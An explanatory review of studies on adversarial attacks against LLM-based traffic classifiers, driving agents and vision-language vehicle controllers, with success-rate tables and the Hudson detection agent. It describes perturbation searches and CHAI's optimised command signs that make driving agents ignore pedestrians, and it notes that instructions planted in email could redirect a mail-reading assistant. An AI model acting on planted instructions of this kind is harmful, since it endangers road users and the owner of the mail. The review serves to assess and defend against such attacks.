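A flow record can't contain a sentence, so an attacker can only perturb its values. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* tested seven open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. A program wrote each flow's features, such as its protocol, duration and bytes sent, into a short description and asked the model to name the type of traffic.

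The attacker never queried these models but knew which features the detector used. The attacker trained a surrogate, a set of boosted decision trees, on public data and changed only the 14 to 27 features that a sender controls directly. The tests allowed each of those features to move by between 1% and 50% of its range. The table gives average success rates for attacks that follow the surrogate's estimated gradient.

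| Dataset | Language models | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CICIDS18 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

The language models were much easier to fool than the boosted trees on RT-IoT2022 and harder to fool on HIKARI-2021, so neither kind of detector is safer in general. The neural network looks strongest, but perhaps only because attacks built on trees transfer poorly to it.

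The study counts any change from the correct class as a success, so these rates don't measure how often an attack would escape notice. A flood of traffic that the model relabels as a port scan counts, although it would still raise an alarm. An answer that matches no class also counts, and the average includes harmless flows that the model misclassified.

Much of the effect didn't require a targeted attack either. On RT-IoT2022, random changes of the same size made one Llama model err 45.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for changes chosen with the surrogate. With the same features in JSON, a common data format, random changes did at least as well as targeted ones. This suggests the models were unstable under small numerical changes in general.

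One proposed explanation is that writing numbers as text magnifies small differences. Raising a byte count from 999 to 1,000 increases it by a tenth of a percent but changes every digit. The study did not isolate this effect from others, such as the way a language model relates every part of its input to every other part.

Even the smallest limit tested, 1% of a feature's range, could allow a large change to a particular flow. If a byte count ranges up to 100,000, 1% of the range is 1,000 bytes, enough to double the size of the padded flow in the earlier example. At this limit, attacks on the language models still succeeded 46.6% of the time on RT-IoT2022. But the attack edited feature values and sent no traffic. It allowed fractional packet counts and did not keep related features consistent, so some of its successes may not correspond to any real flow. On NSL-KDD, rounding the counts to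 whole numbers cut the success rate by about a quarter when the allowed changes were large.

Rounding each feature to coarse steps before classification protected the boosted trees much better than the language models. It cut the attack's success on the trees by 57% to 60% on two datasets, but on language models it cut success by at most 13% and in one case raised it by 14%. Adversarial training nearly eliminated successful attacks on the trees, but the study did not try it on language models.

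### A language model that resisted evasion

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* reported a more favourable result for RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned to label flows as benign or malicious. Their attack needed neither queries nor a surrogate. It moved 23 of the 29 features part of the way towards the average benign flow, without distinguishing the features a sender controls from the rest.

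| Distance moved towards the average benign flow | Boosted trees, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 61.9% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 77.2% | 94.5% |
| 70% | 65.5% | 92.5% |

On the first network, both detectors raised false alarms on less than 1% of benign flows, so RoBERTa didn't score well simply by calling everything an attack. But when the researchers moved it to a second network, it flagged 38,780 of 50,000 benign flows (78%), while the boosted trees flagged about 27%. An operator would soon switch off a detector that raised so many false alarms, however well it resisted evasion. RoBERTa also processed only about a hundred flows a second, while the trees processed about a million.

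The two studies differ in too many ways to show which design choice protects a detector. One attack used a decision-tree surrogate, while the other moved every flow towards the same average without using a model. RoBERTa had also been trained on the traffic, but training alone doesn't guarantee resistance. The first study's two fine-tuned Qwen models were the easiest language models to fool on CICIDS18, with attack success rates of 77.3% and 74.2%.

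Neither attack relied on a model following instructions. A detector that passed packet contents to an instruction-following model would give the attacker a place to plant instructions, as a mail filter does. RoBERTa wouldn't be vulnerable in the same way, because it only outputs a class and would classify a planted instruction along with the rest of the text.

### Changing one number in a driving prompt

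Driving agents that read a text description of the scene have the same weakness as flow-based detectors. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) attacked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned to predict a car's position over the next four seconds and whether it would change lanes. The data came from drone recordings of German motorways. Each prompt listed the car's own movements and the types, speeds and distances of up to eight neighbouring vehicles.

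The attacker could query the model and change one number for one neighbouring vehicle by up to 10%. A real attacker might do this by spoofing a sensor or sending false data over the radio links that some vehicles use to share information. Wang and Liu instead edited the prompts directly.

Their search, differential evolution, keeps five candidates, each consisting of a feature and a change to it. In simplified form, it makes a new candidate from three old ones:

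v = x₁ + 0.5 · (x₂ − x₃)

If the three changes are +4%, +10% and −2%, the new change is +10%. The search keeps a new candidate if it increases the prediction error, and stops after about ten rounds, which takes roughly 55 queries per scene.

The average position error after four seconds rose 29%, from 0.70 to 0.90 metres. The model recognised every car that stayed in its lane before the attack, but wrongly predicted a lane change for 24% of them during it. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect, so this attack needed the search, unlike those in the intrusion tests.

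| Model | Lane-change F1, no attack | Lane-change F1, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 92% | 81% |
| The same, with less fine-tuning | 90% | 84% |
| The same, writing out its reasoning | 95% | 88% |
| 7 billion parameters | 87% | 80% |

Wang and Liu suggest that longer fine-tuning makes the model rely too heavily on exact values, and that written reasoning spreads its attention over more features. The differences are modest and come from 1,000 scenes with one random seed, so they only weakly support either explanation.

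The attack also requires more knowledge than querying the model provides. The search measures the prediction error by comparing each answer with where the car actually went, which a real attacker wouldn't know yet. The attacker would also have to reproduce the rest of the victim's prompt for every query. The experiment ended with the prediction, so it doesn't show whether the prediction would make a car brake or swerve.

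### Commands on signs

An attacker can present whole sentences to a model that takes input from a camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used signs to give commands to vision-language models that control vehicles. The attacker could query the target model beforehand and knew the developer's standing instructions to it, but not its parameters. The attacker could choose a sign's words, colours, font, size and position, but could not touch the vehicle.

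A sign with a plain command often fails. In one example, a driving agent running on GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed. When the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the same word, the agent drove on. Their attack therefore searches for wording and appearance together. In outline, it looks for

max over v, θ of the average over images I of P( f(p, g(I, v, θ)) = yᵗ )

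Here v is the wording, θ is the sign's appearance, and g is the function that places the sign in image I. The model f receives this image with the developer's prompt p, and yᵗ is the answer the attacker wants. The attack averages over several images because the attacker knows roughly what the scene will look like, but not which picture the camera will take. Athalye and colleagues averaged over viewing conditions for their turtle for the same reason.

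| System | Highest reported success rate |
|---|---|
| DriveLM, a driving agent | 81.8% |
| Drone choosing an emergency landing site, in simulation | 72.8% |
| CloudTrack, which follows objects from the air | 95.5% |
| Real robotic vehicle | At least 87% |

The signs also worked in scenes not used in the search, and in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mix of English and Spanish. Burbano and colleagues report these rates as "up to" each figure, so a typical attack may do worse.

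Unlike the stickers on stop signs, these signs carry text that a person can read, and they exploit the model's tendency to act on written text. The example with the colours shows that the way the words look can also determine whether the model follows them, so the search also perturbs the image.

Commands on signs are harder to defend against than instructions in spam. A filter can treat everything in an email as evidence, because no legitimate email needs to contain instructions for the filter's verdict. A car has to obey some written commands, such as those on stop signs and diversion notices. Its developers therefore can't train the model to ignore all commands in the scene, and the model has to distinguish signs that have authority over the car from those that don't.

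### Language models that notice an attack

A language model can also make a car harder to deceive. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), Song, Ozmen and colleagues first tested four existing agents that read text descriptions of the scene. In simulation, attacks that hid, invented, mislabelled or moved objects made these agents crash or break traffic rules 63% of the time.

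The researchers then built Hudson, an agent that describes seven successive frames from the car's perception software and asks a language model to check them for inconsistencies. An object may be out of place, such as a stop sign on a motorway. It may move in a way that doesn't match its speed, or it may vanish or change its label between frames. If the model finds a problem, it uses the earlier frames to estimate what is really there, then chooses an action such as slowing down or changing lanes.

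With GPT-4, Hudson detected 83.3% of 3,300 simulated attacks and chose a safe action in 86.4%. Without the driving instructions, which included the consistency checks, GPT-4 chose a safe action in only 14.5% of 330 tests and never flagged a scene as inconsistent, even though it could detect inconsistencies when prompted to check for them.

| Attack | Noticed | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a stop sign into a speed limit | 100% | 100% |
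| Removes a vehicle, stop sign or pedestrian | 100% | 100% |
| Adds a stop sign | 90% | 13% |
| Adds a pedestrian | 72% | 77% |
| Moves a pedestrian into the car's path | 25% | 73% |
| Moves the vehicle ahead out of the lane | 48% | 45% |

Hudson usually detected a fake stop sign but stopped anyway, because ignoring a real one would be more dangerous. Fake signs are therefore a problem for a car that reasons about its surroundings as well as for one that only stores signs in memory. In 100 ordinary scenes, Hudson always chose a safe action, though it wrongly flagged seven scenes as inconsistent and slowed unnecessarily in ten.

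The perfect scores for altered and missing objects depend on when the attack begins. Each test gave the model four clean frames before three altered ones, and it did worse with fewer clean frames. A sticker is already on a stop sign when the sign comes into view, so the label might never change in a way Hudson could detect. The attacks also did not adapt to Hudson's checks.

GPT-4 took an average of 11.8 seconds to respond, and a car travelling at 15 m/s would cover 177 metres in that time. The smaller Llama-3-8B took 3.2 seconds, equivalent to 48 metres at the same speed, and chose a safe action in 73.9% of attacks. Both are too slow for emergency decisions, though newer models may be quicker.

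Song and colleagues gave Hudson text descriptions partly to protect it from planted instructions. An attacker can change a label or a number in the description but can't add a sentence, because Hudson's template gives only a sign's type and value. That protection would disappear if the software also copied the sign's wording. CHAI's results support the decision to avoid camera images. Even a fixed template leaves the numbers open to attack, however. The Hudson tests used conspicuous changes, such as a vehicle disappearing, rather than the 10% adjustments that misled Wang and Liu's model.

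### Have these attacks reached real products?

None of these studies attacked a mail service, a commercial intrusion detector or a production car. Sultana and colleagues used a commercial model, GPT-4o, but they wrote the filter's prompt themselves and gave the model only the text of each message. A mail provider can also check the links and the sender's reputation. The traffic experiments used recorded datasets, as did Wang and Liu's, and Hudson ran in a simulator. The only physical test was CHAI's, on a robotic research vehicle, and it doesn't show how a production car would react.

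Companies already use language models in security. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* mentions Microsoft's Copilot for Security, which processes network data alongside threat information. The paper describes production use of language models as detectors as still limited, and its tests did not include Microsoft's product. Other detectors may also check the traffic before an assistant summarises the alerts for an analyst, so a wrong answer from the assistant wouldn't necessarily hide an attack.

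Success in the laboratory poorly predicts success on commercial cars, as the stop-sign stickers showed. Written commands might transfer better, because large letters are legible on camera from many angles. But the commands would work only if the car's software passed them to a model that could act on them.

An instruction planted in an email may be dangerous even if it has no effect on the spam filter. If the message reaches the inbox, an AI assistant that later reads the user's mail might follow the instruction.
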